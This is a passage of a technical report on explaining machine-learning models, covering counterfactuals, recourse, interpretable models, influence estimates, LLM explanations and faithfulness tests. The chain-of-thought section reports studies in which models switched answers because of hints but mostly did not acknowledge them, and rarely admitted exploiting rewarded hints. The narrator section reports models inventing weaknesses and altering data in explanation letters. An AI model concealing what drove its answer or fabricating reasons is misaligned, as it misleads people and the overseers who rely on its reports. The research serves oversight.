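The first part measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the actual case x. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on how the engineer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's typical spread in the data:

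d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. Using this measure tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

They tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. A plain squared distance favoured changing the earlier grades, because these span a narrow range, and it produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6. The scaled distance changed only the exam score for the three white students in the example. For the two Black students it also changed their race to white, which exposed a bias in the model.

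A counterfactual is faithful to the model in that an engineer can confirm it by running the model on the changed input. But it describes only one way to change the output. The same biased model scored the white students, yet none of their counterfactuals involved changing race. An auditor who saw only those three could wrongly conclude that the model did not use race.

### Making a counterfactual usable

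The nearest input may be impossible in reality. In the law school example, race could only be 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 until the researchers restricted it. Images are harder, because a change too small to see can flip a classifier's output, and the altered picture is not quite like any real photograph. Some methods avoid this problem by searching real past cases, which works only if there are enough of them. *PAR* (2026) notes that one such method, FACE, estimates how densely past cases cluster and works poorly with many features.

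The change should also be one that somebody can make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish features that nobody can change, such as race, from those a person can act on, such as a bank balance. A credit score is in between, because it can change, but only as a result of something else.

Often several different changes would alter the prediction. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) describes DiCE, a tool that searches for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the case but different from each other. Users can limit each feature's range or choose which features may vary. For the pump, changing vibration and changing temperature give equally close counterfactuals. An operator who sees only the temperature counterfactual will check the thermometer and may never suspect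 the vibration sensor.

*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 27 methods, shows that these goals conflict. One of its data sets, on reoffending, has seven features. For a linear model, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed one feature per person, while two methods designed to give counterfactuals that stay valid when the model changes altered all seven. With a small neural network, the Wachter method found a working counterfactual for only 74% of people. DiCE found one for everybody but took 255 seconds for at most 50 people. That is at least five seconds each, which is too slow for a message that must appear within two seconds of an alarm.

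### Symptoms and repairs

Like an attribution score, a counterfactual such as "return vibration to normal" doesn't tell the operator what to repair. If a worn bearing is causing both vibration and heat, for example, the counterfactual doesn't identify the bearing.

| Action | Readings afterwards | Risk according to the model | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp the vibration with rubber mounts | Temperature still high | 0.20 | Still worn |
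| Point a fan at the casing | Vibration still high | 0.30 | Still worn |
| Do the overdue service but leave the bearing | Both still high | 0.65 | Still worn |
| Replace the bearing only | Both normal | 0.10 | New |

A new bearing would change two readings, but changing one is enough to stop the alarm, so a search for the nearest input that stops it would never find the readings a new bearing would produce.

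Recourse means actions that would get a person a better decision. Karimi and colleagues base it on a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable affects the others. In their example, a bank approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. A counterfactual might suggest a salary of $100,000. But if people in this position save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and the applicant qualifies at $85,000.

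This method saves the applicant effort, but it still aims only to change the model's output. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes an insurance model that assigns minivans a low risk because careful drivers tend to own them. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets a better score without becoming a safer driver.

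*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) presents their later method, which looks for the action that takes the least effort and is likely enough to improve a person's real situation. It therefore only recommends changing causes of the outcome. In a simulation of hiring programmers, ordinary counterfactuals recommended that applicants add more activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while the new method recommended getting a degree or more experience. In the three simulations where people could game the model, the older methods improved almost nobody's real situation. The new method reliably improved people's situations, but its recommendations took more effort to follow.

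All these results assume that the causal model is correct, but König and colleagues concede that correct models are rarely available. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) partly deals with this problem by averaging over many possible causal models. A correct model is probably easier to build for a plant than for a bank, because engineers already know a good deal about how bearings fail.

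Advice can also stop working when the model is retrained. If many people follow it, they change the data the next version learns from. For this reason, *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) advises organisations against relying on standard counterfactuals, and also against causal recourse that aims only at the model's output. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, instead retrain the model repeatedly on people's expected responses until it stops changing. They prove that this works for linear models if the responses are not too strong. Ahmed and colleagues used seven methods designed for robustness to explain one neural network, then checked the advice against a second network trained on later data. The share of advice that still worked ranged from 34% to 100%.

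Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. One intended use was letting people check their data for mistakes, and a mistake in one value need not affect the others. A stuck thermometer, for example, changes only the temperature reading. An ordinary counterfactual is therefore well suited to deciding which sensor to check, but not to choosing a repair.

The distinction also applies to newer methods for sensor records. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes methods that keep a counterfactual signal realistic, for example by changing one continuous stretch of it. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) extends counterfactuals to models that predict a machine's remaining life from several sensors over time. These counterfactuals show how a different operating history would have lengthened the predicted life. Nobody can change that history, and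 running the next machine differently will help only if the changed readings are causes of wear.

### Similar past cases

A technician choosing between the bearings and the cooling may learn more from a similar pump that somebody has already repaired. Software finds one by calculating the distance between the current readings and those of each past case.

| | Vibration (mm/s) | Casing temperature (°C) | Fault found |
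|---|---|---|---|
| Current pump | 9 | 85 | Unknown |
| Case A | 8.5 | 75 | Worn bearing |
| Case B | 4 | 84 | Blocked cooling |

If the software adds the raw differences, case A is 10.5 away and case B is 6 away, so the technician starts with the cooling. If it first divides each difference by how much that measurement typically varies, say 1 mm/s for vibration and 10°C for temperature, case A is 1.5 away and case B is 5.1 away, so the technician starts with the bearing. For images and long sensor records, engineers often compare the numbers in a late layer of a neural network instead of the raw data, which makes the choice of scale harder to see.

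A past case includes information that was not available to the model, such as the fault, the repair and whether the alarm came back. This makes it useful for troubleshooting, and one power plant's dashboard already shows operators similar past anomalies. For the same reason, the case is evidence about the pump and may have little to do with why the model raised the alarm.

A similar case can mislead when the important difference isn't in the readings. The pump in Case A may have moved cold water while the current one moves hot oil. The recorded fault may also be wrong, for instance if a technician replaced the bearing, closed the job and never learned that the pump failed again a month later. Even the nearest case may have very different readings. Showing several cases with their distances, including any with a different fault, would help the technician notice these problems.

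### Influential training examples

Developers instead want to know which past cases made the model behave as it does. Suppose a plant estimates risk from the records of 20 pumps that had both warning signs, of which 14 failed. The estimate is 14/20, or 0.70. Without one of the failed pumps it would be 13/19, or 0.68, and without one of the healthy pumps it would be 14/19, or 0.74. Each failed pump therefore raises the estimate by about 0.02, and each healthy one lowers it by about 0.04.

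Measuring this directly for a neural network means retraining it without each example in turn, which is far too slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result from a single trained model:

Influence of z on a test case = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example, and ∇L shows how that error changes as the model's parameters change. H reflects how strongly the rest of the training data constrain those parameters. A training example has a large influence if it shifts the parameters in a way that affects the test case and the other data only weakly constrain that shift. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

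Influential examples don't have to look similar to the test case. Koh and Liang found a training picture of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two as very different. A search for similar pictures would have missed that training picture.

Newer methods are designed for larger networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that datamodels are built by retraining many networks on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear formula to the results. TRAK needs much less computation because it approximates the network as a linear model, compresses the gradients and averages over a few trained networks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that TRAK's exact ranking of examples can be far off, although it reliably finds the most influential ones.

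Chance also limits the precision of any such method. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared how much a network's output varied with the training subset and with the random seed. For a small image classifier, the seed typically caused 3.4 times as much variance as the training subset. For two language tasks, it caused 0.2 and 0.4 times as much. Developers can therefore learn little about the data from retraining the image classifier once, and need to average over several runs.

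A developer can use a short list of influential examples to look for mislabelled records, but the list is of little use to an operator who has five minutes to decide.

### Models that people can read

Interpretable models include scoring lists and small decision trees. A scoring list gives points for each warning sign. For the pump alarm, high vibration and high temperature could score one point each, with the alarm sounding at two. This list reproduces all eight alarm decisions but discards the risk figures. A small decision tree checks whether vibration is high and, if so, whether temperature is high too.

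An additive model has one curve per feature, and a person can read a contribution off each curve and add them up:

g(risk) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and g converts the risk to a scale on which contributions add up. The last sum covers a few pairs of features that interact, and the software can draw each pair as a heatmap. The pump formula is an additive model with one such pair. If vibration were a measurement instead of a yes/no feature, its curve might stay flat up to 4 mm/s and then climb.

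Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) show what such a model can reveal in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another model consisted of readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with asthma.

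The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A model that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have put them in serious danger. The team assumed the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned, so they chose a less accurate model they could read.

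Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients and 46 features. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can set such a term to zero or redraw it without changing the rest of the model. The heart-rate curve also revealed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had recorded normal rates as zero.

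Accuracy tests would not have caught the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), a set of lecture slides, Caruana points out that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which only needs to predict what will happen under current care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose patients' care.

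To make the discovery, somebody had to read the model and also know that asthma is dangerous. A validator can study the additive model's 56 terms over several weeks, but an operator can't do that during an alarm. Related features can also share an effect. For example, if engineers deleted asthma from the data and retrained the model, the curve for wheezing might show part of the same pattern.

### Is the black box more accurate?

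In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that engineers should use interpretable models when a decision could seriously harm someone, and that explaining a black box instead perpetuates bad practice. An interpretable model is its own explanation, which avoids the risk that a post-hoc explanation is wrong about the model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

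For data in tables, such as loan applications and hourly sensor summaries, the evidence mostly supports Rudin against the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Two studies tested the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model that builds its curves from many small trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared it with leading black-box models on 40 data sets, and *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did so for heart disease. The table gives their results with those of Caruana and colleagues. The measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

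| Data | Additive model | Black-box models |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.858 | 0.846 to 0.849 |
| Hospital readmission within 30 days | 0.783 | 0.767 to 0.784 |
| Heart-disease screening | 0.843 | 0.839 to 0.844 |
| Average of 40 data sets | 0.919 | 0.917 |

The EBM's small lead on the 40 data sets comes from the 16 artificial ones. On the 24 real ones, the reported averages imply that the EBM and the two best black boxes were within about 0.001 of each other. In the heart-disease study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL, a large network pretrained for tables, took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The two were equally accurate overall, but their scores for individual people had a correlation of only 0.83, so some people would get noticeably different risk estimates depending on which model a hospital chose.

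Simpler models can do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compared logistic regression and single decision trees with XGBoost, a leading black-box method, on seven data sets, using a score from 0 to 1 that weights all classes equally. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.36, a single tree 0.93 and XGBoost 0.97. On another, the scores were 0.22, 0.45 and 0.64. An engineer who tries only logistic regression could easily conclude that interpretable models don't work.

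*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, though they are not the shortest models to read. The methods that search for very small models took much longer to train. A sensible procedure for tabular data is to train an EBM alongside the black box and use the black box only if it is better by a margin that matters for the decision.

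The case for models that can be read directly is weaker for images, language and long sensor records. A curve for one pixel means nothing, because the same pixel may show a crack in one picture and a shadow in the next. Single readings from a vibration sensor that takes 20,000 a second have the same problem. A network has to learn its own features from the raw data, and people can't read those features.

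Rudin lists computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace black boxes. Some networks, for instance, classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training pictures, and they can display those stored parts. But the network computes the resemblance from internal numbers, so a person may see a similar shape where the network responded to a similar colour.

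A better option for the vibration record is to calculate a few quantities engineers understand, such as the energy at the frequency a damaged bearing produces, and give those to an additive model. This works well when engineers know which faults to look for, though a network trained on the raw signal may detect one they didn't think of. There is no similar short list of quantities for open-ended language, and nobody has built a readable model that can draft a maintenance report or answer an operator's questions as well as a large language model.

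## Explanations of large language models

Suppose the plant gives a large language model six months of maintenance logs and asks what to do about the vibrating pump. The model recommends replacing the bearing, and the operator asks why. The methods that explained the pump alarm help little here.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the logs might contain 5,000 of them. Occlusion would need 5,001 runs, and exact Shapley values would need 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Sampling and gradients need less computation but still produce thousands of scores, and an operator can learn very little from a high score for the word "hot" in an entry from March. Attribution also requires a single number to divide among the inputs. The pump alarm produces one risk figure, but the language model's answer is a few hundred tokens, each with its own probability. An engineer could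 explain the probability of the word "bearing", but the model might have recommended the same repair in different words.

Agents are even harder to explain. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a stock database and reading the results. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent. They first had to reduce each run to six yes/no features, such as whether the agent had kept track of the situation correctly. SHAP could then rank those features by how strongly they were associated with success across runs, but it could not show where a particular run had gone wrong.

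### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, and the engineer gets it without running a separate method. To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

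Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how they added biasing details to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, which changed the models' answers but were never mentioned in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same study, "well under 20%", which may describe particular hints rather than the averages. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

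Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. The rate depended little on model size but heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79% of the time, but only 36% when the hint was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

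These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because its hints were more explicit and its definition of acknowledgement was broader. Judging the same responses differently raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some switches may have happened by chance. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for predicting how often a deployed model will leave something out.

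The answer a user sees is usually less complete than the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. In 55% of them, an acknowledgement of the hint appeared only in the reasoning, and in 12% there was no acknowledgement in either the reasoning or the answer. A company that stores only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

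*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a model's written reasoning can omit the real cause of its answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the written steps and the steps affect the answer. But the prompt can also affect the answer directly, so a hint can change the answer while the steps stay almost the same. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, though reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. A model that can copy the answer from a hint hardly needs to reason, so hint tests may examine written reasoning where it is least faithful.

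*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence in favour of models' own explanations, which helped observers predict what a model would do with other inputs. However, about 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from small ones, led every observer to the wrong prediction.

An engineer can use a model's written reasoning to decide what to check, but cannot treat it as a record of the computation. Suppose a model is diagnosing a pump fault, and a supervisor has written "I think it's the bearing" in the pump's log. If the model's reasoning mentions the remark, the engineer knows to check whether it influenced the answer. The remark may have decided the answer even if the reasoning discusses only the sensor readings. To find out, the engineer can delete the remark and run the model again several times.

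### Citations and retrieved sources

A citation lets the operator check the recommendation without knowing how the model reached it. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and has the model cite them in its answer. If the model cites the page of the pump manual that links this kind of vibration to bearing wear, the operator can read that page. Doctors and teachers interviewed by Mansi and colleagues wanted this kind of trusted reference.

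A correct citation can still be unfaithful as an explanation. The model may have recommended the bearing repair because of the supervisor's remark and then cited a manual page that happens to agree. This may not matter to the operator, since the page supports the repair either way. But a developer investigating why the model keeps recommending bearing repairs needs to know whether the page influenced the answer, and can check by removing it from the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. Chaduvula and colleagues note that displays of a model's attention, the weights it places on earlier tokens, are not generally a faithful explanation, and that systems often need a separate record of which sources they used.

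The reader has to check the source as well as the accuracy of the quotation. The manual may cover a different pump, or the source may be wrong, and the model can't be relied on to detect either problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models were influenced by how methodical a source sounded but hardly at all by whether its statistics were possible. Letting the models reason first did not help. An operator may have only five minutes to check, so the software should link to the exact paragraph rather than to a 200-page manual.

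### Records of what an agent did

For an agent, engineers can keep a trace, which records each tool call in order, along with its inputs and results.

In the airline runs, Chaduvula and colleagues had another language model check each trace for six kinds of fault. The fault most clearly associated with failure was losing track of the situation, for example by working from an outdated booking. The reported rates imply that 6 of the 16 runs with this fault succeeded, compared with 25 of the 34 without it. But incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs than in failed ones, perhaps because the agent could recover from them. So an engineer who finds a fault in a trace hasn't necessarily found the cause of the failure. The sample is small, and the paper's overall count of 28 successes doesn't match the 31 that these rates imply.

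Traces can be far too long to read, so a language model can be used to summarise them. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, using agents that answer questions with tools. Human evaluators judged 46% of 26 direct summaries unfaithful to the trace, although they considered 73% reasonably complete. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the summaries far too highly. Of the direct summaries rated by both the model and the humans, the model rated 83% satisfactory overall, compared with 22% for the humans.

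Vineis and colleagues get better results by building a structured report first. Their software splits the task into requirements. At each step it records whether the agent acts as if a requirement has been met, and whether the trace contains evidence that it has. Suppose an agent must order a bearing that fits the pump and arrives by Friday. If it places the order before any tool has returned a delivery date, the report marks the Friday requirement as "ungrounded". If the supplier's page gives the date but the agent keeps searching for it, the report marks the evidence as missed.

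Under strict scoring, these reports correctly captured 82% of what human annotators found in the traces. When the researchers simply asked a language model to fill in the same form, it captured 6%. The human comparison covered only 32 traces from 12 questions. The summaries came from a small, inexpensive model, so a stronger one might do better.

A trace shows what the agent did and what information it had at the time, which is often enough to find the step to repair. It doesn't show why the agent chose one supplier over another that also met both requirements. Any reason the agent wrote down has the same weaknesses as other written reasoning. As Vineis and colleagues stress, nobody can reconstruct a step the software did not log.

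### Reading the model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that developers train to detect something, such as a harmful request, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that breaks the activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to label each feature with a concept people recognise.

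Activations may contain information that the written reasoning leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study in which probes predicted, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes did this just as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning.

A few large companies already use probes in products. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that Google uses them to detect misuse of Gemini, and that Anthropic has evaluated increasingly sophisticated probes on live traffic. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes built on a sparse autoencoder that detect personal data for AI agents at Rakuten, an online retailer. Goodfire, which supplied the technology, says the probes performed about as well as a language model used as a judge, at far lower cost. *Same Probe, Different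 Numbers* (2026) identifies low cost as the main attraction of probes, because they reuse numbers the model has to compute anyway.

Probes can detect specific content, such as a home address in a message, but they don't explain why the model recommended a bearing.

There is little sign that ordinary product teams regularly use activations for detection or explanation. Few practitioners in the questionnaire by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used mechanistic interpretability. A team that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) says that teams running their own models lack suitable tools, because research software runs one experiment at a time while production software processes many users' requests together. A team would therefore have to modify the production software itself. Khatri's company and Blum and colleagues both released systems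 in 2026 to solve this problem, which suggests that the standard tools had not solved it.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three tools that read a model's activations help explain ordinary, unplanned behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The familiar names had apparently caused the error.

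The researchers collected many such cases and asked a second language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the three tools than with the conversation alone. The tools usually identified both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool describes activations in plain English, and its descriptions included a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In earlier tests, similar tools helped find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so they may be better at finding hidden problems than at explaining everyday mistakes. The researchers excluded methods that change activations, so the result doesn't cover them.

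Their method for finding the causes may be more useful to a product team. They edit the prompt and count how often the behaviour recurs, which requires only the model's outputs. A complete automated investigation cost about $1 to $2.

### Language models as narrators

Engineers also use language models to explain other models. A bank might calculate SHAP scores for a refused loan, then have a language model turn them into a letter. The bank can check the letter against the scores, and researchers have found that such letters often don't match them.

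In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three highest SHAP scores for each of 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The table shows how often the models correctly stated a feature's value, its order of importance, and whether it counted for or against the person.

| Language model | Direction | Value | Order |
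|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 92.9% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 95.5% | 72.5% |

Stronger models have come out since, so the best current rates are probably higher. But the 98.6% rate is per feature, so with three features in each letter, up to about 4% of letters would have the wrong direction for at least one feature.

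In most of the errors in direction (86%), the explanation presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the credit data, for instance, having no checking account counted in applicants' favour, which sounds wrong, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. *How good is my story?* (2024) had already found signs that language models "correct" scores that look unreasonable to them. Such corrections are particularly unhelpful to a developer, because a surprising score may be the first sign of a fault, as when the pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma.

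Some language models also invented facts. When all three scores favoured students whom the predictive model had predicted to fail, two of the language models made up a weakness, such as "you've faced challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini replaced some employees' data with the most common value among successful employees and adjusted the explanation to fit. It also cited poor health as a factor in the decision for some students, even though the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health.

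In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in this group, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Removing sex, age and health from the prompt did not prevent such errors, and it made GPT-4o mini replace data more often.

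Software can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the letter. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) used one language model to extract each feature's direction, value and rank from the text. A simple program compared these with the SHAP table, and another language model rewrote the text to fix any mismatch. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 3 out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose the worst of four batches to start with, which left more room for improvement. Adding a step to improve the writing style made the order of importance less accurate.

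This check compares the letter only with the SHAP scores, so it can't detect problems with the scores themselves, such as a poorly chosen reference input. If a lender needs only a short list of reasons, fixed phrases are safer, because the program looks up an approved sentence for each feature and direction instead of generating new text.

### Checking explanations at scale

Explanations that a language model writes without any scores behind them are harder to check. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine practitioners and researchers about how they evaluate AI-generated explanations and similar text. All nine said that automated judges and metrics were becoming popular. The five who worked at large technology companies almost always used them, because people could not review the text quickly enough. One said, "In practice, we do not inspect every example,"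 and found sampling unsatisfactory. Participants also had trouble telling what a score meant or whether it was right, and one trusted a score only when it agreed with their own judgement.

The researchers then built ExCritique, a visual tool for examining explanations from models that answer questions about pictures. It shows how three quality scores are distributed across a data set, lets users filter for unusual combinations, and displays the evidence behind each score. In one example, a model said that a cow and a sheep had a symbiotic relationship, when the correct answer was that they compete. Its explanation got full marks on one metric simply for mentioning both animals, so a reviewer who saw only that score would have accepted it. It got low marks on another metric for making claims that the picture did not support.

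Sixteen other people, mostly PhD students, tried ExCritique and a spreadsheet-style display for ten minutes each. They flagged an average of 2.4 possible problems using ExCritique and 1.7 using the spreadsheet, though nobody verified that the problems were real. They opened about six explanations in ten minutes with either tool. At that pace, one person would need around 27 hours to open a thousand.

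## How to test whether an explanation is true to the model

To test an explanation, engineers can change the input or the model, run the explanation method again and compare the results. If they only read the explanation, they can judge little more than whether it sounds right.

Practitioners can test an explanation for faithfulness to the model, stability and completeness. An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed. A set of scores is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a reference input.

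Completeness takes one line of code to check, but passing is weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model. Scores of 0.05 for vibration, 0.05 for temperature and 0.55 for overdue service are badly wrong for the pump, yet they add up to 0.65, just as its Shapley values do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to be complete pass automatically. For those methods, a failure usually means a programming mistake or too few samples.

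A faithful explanation may also look wrong. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark in which seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. The fault could lie with the heatmaps or with models that relied on the wrong part of the picture, as the horse classifier did.

### Deleting features in order

The most common test of faithfulness has four steps:

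1. Rank the features by score.
2. Replace the top feature with its reference value and run the model.
3. Continue down the list, running the model each time.
4. Compare the outputs with those from a random order.

If the ranking is faithful, deleting features in ranked order should make the output fall quickly. For the pump with all three warning signs, deleting vibration, then temperature, then service takes the risk from 0.70 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, an average of 0.12. The reverse order gives 0.65, 0.25 and 0.05, an average of 0.32. An insertion test starts from the reference input, restores features in ranked order and checks that the output rises quickly.

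Deleting temperature means replacing it with a reference temperature, so the test result depends on the reference, as the scores do. For a pump that always runs hot, temperature scores 0 against a hot reference. If the test uses the same reference, the risk stays at 0.70 and the score passes. If the test uses a cool pump's temperature instead, the risk falls by 0.40 and the same score fails.

Some tests delete each feature alone and report the correlation between the features' scores and the resulting falls in output. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlations for the pump's two sets of Shapley values follow.

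| Scores for vibration, temperature, service | Test deletes to a cool pump | Test deletes to a hot-running pump |
|---|---|---|
| Cool reference: 0.35, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Hot-running reference: 0.50, 0, 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Both sets are correct, yet each beats the other when the test uses its own reference.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and also found that the methods' ranking changed considerably depending on whether the test replaced pixels with zeros, averages or noise. They proved that this happens even with linear models. Suppose a model computes 2A + B for a case where A is 1 and B is 5. Setting B to zero lowers the output by 5, while setting A to zero lowers it by only 2. But adding a small amount of noise to A changes the output twice as much as adding the same amount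 to B. Setting inputs to zero therefore favours methods such as integrated gradients, while adding noise favours plain gradients.

Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from pictures very unlike the training data. None of the usual ways of replacing part of a picture both removed the information and kept the picture realistic. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if the model's training covered inputs altered in the same way. Another remedy, ROAR, deletes the features ranked most important from the whole data set and retrains the model. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, many popular methods did no better than random on this test. But ROAR tests the retrained model, which may rely on different features from the deployed one.

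Engineers also have to decide what counts as passing. Suppose an explanation of the pump alarm lists only vibration. It passes a test that deletes vibration, because the alarm stops, but fails one that keeps only vibration, because vibration alone doesn't sound the alarm. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight criteria and proves that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

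They argue that no single criterion is correct and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. This seems right. An operator who reads "This alarm depends on the temperature reading" will assume that a normal reading would have stopped the alarm, so the test should substitute a normal temperature.

Credit refusals are less clear-cut. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the principal reasons for a refusal by their Shapley values, calculated relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to its own faithfulness test. It favours factors that tend to be among those replaced with the approved applicant's values when the replacement most improves the refused applicant's score. It does not check whether correcting those factors would have reversed the refusal.

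### Randomising the model

Some heatmaps look convincing but barely depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputes the heatmap after each layer. The randomised network can no longer do its task, so a heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

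Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

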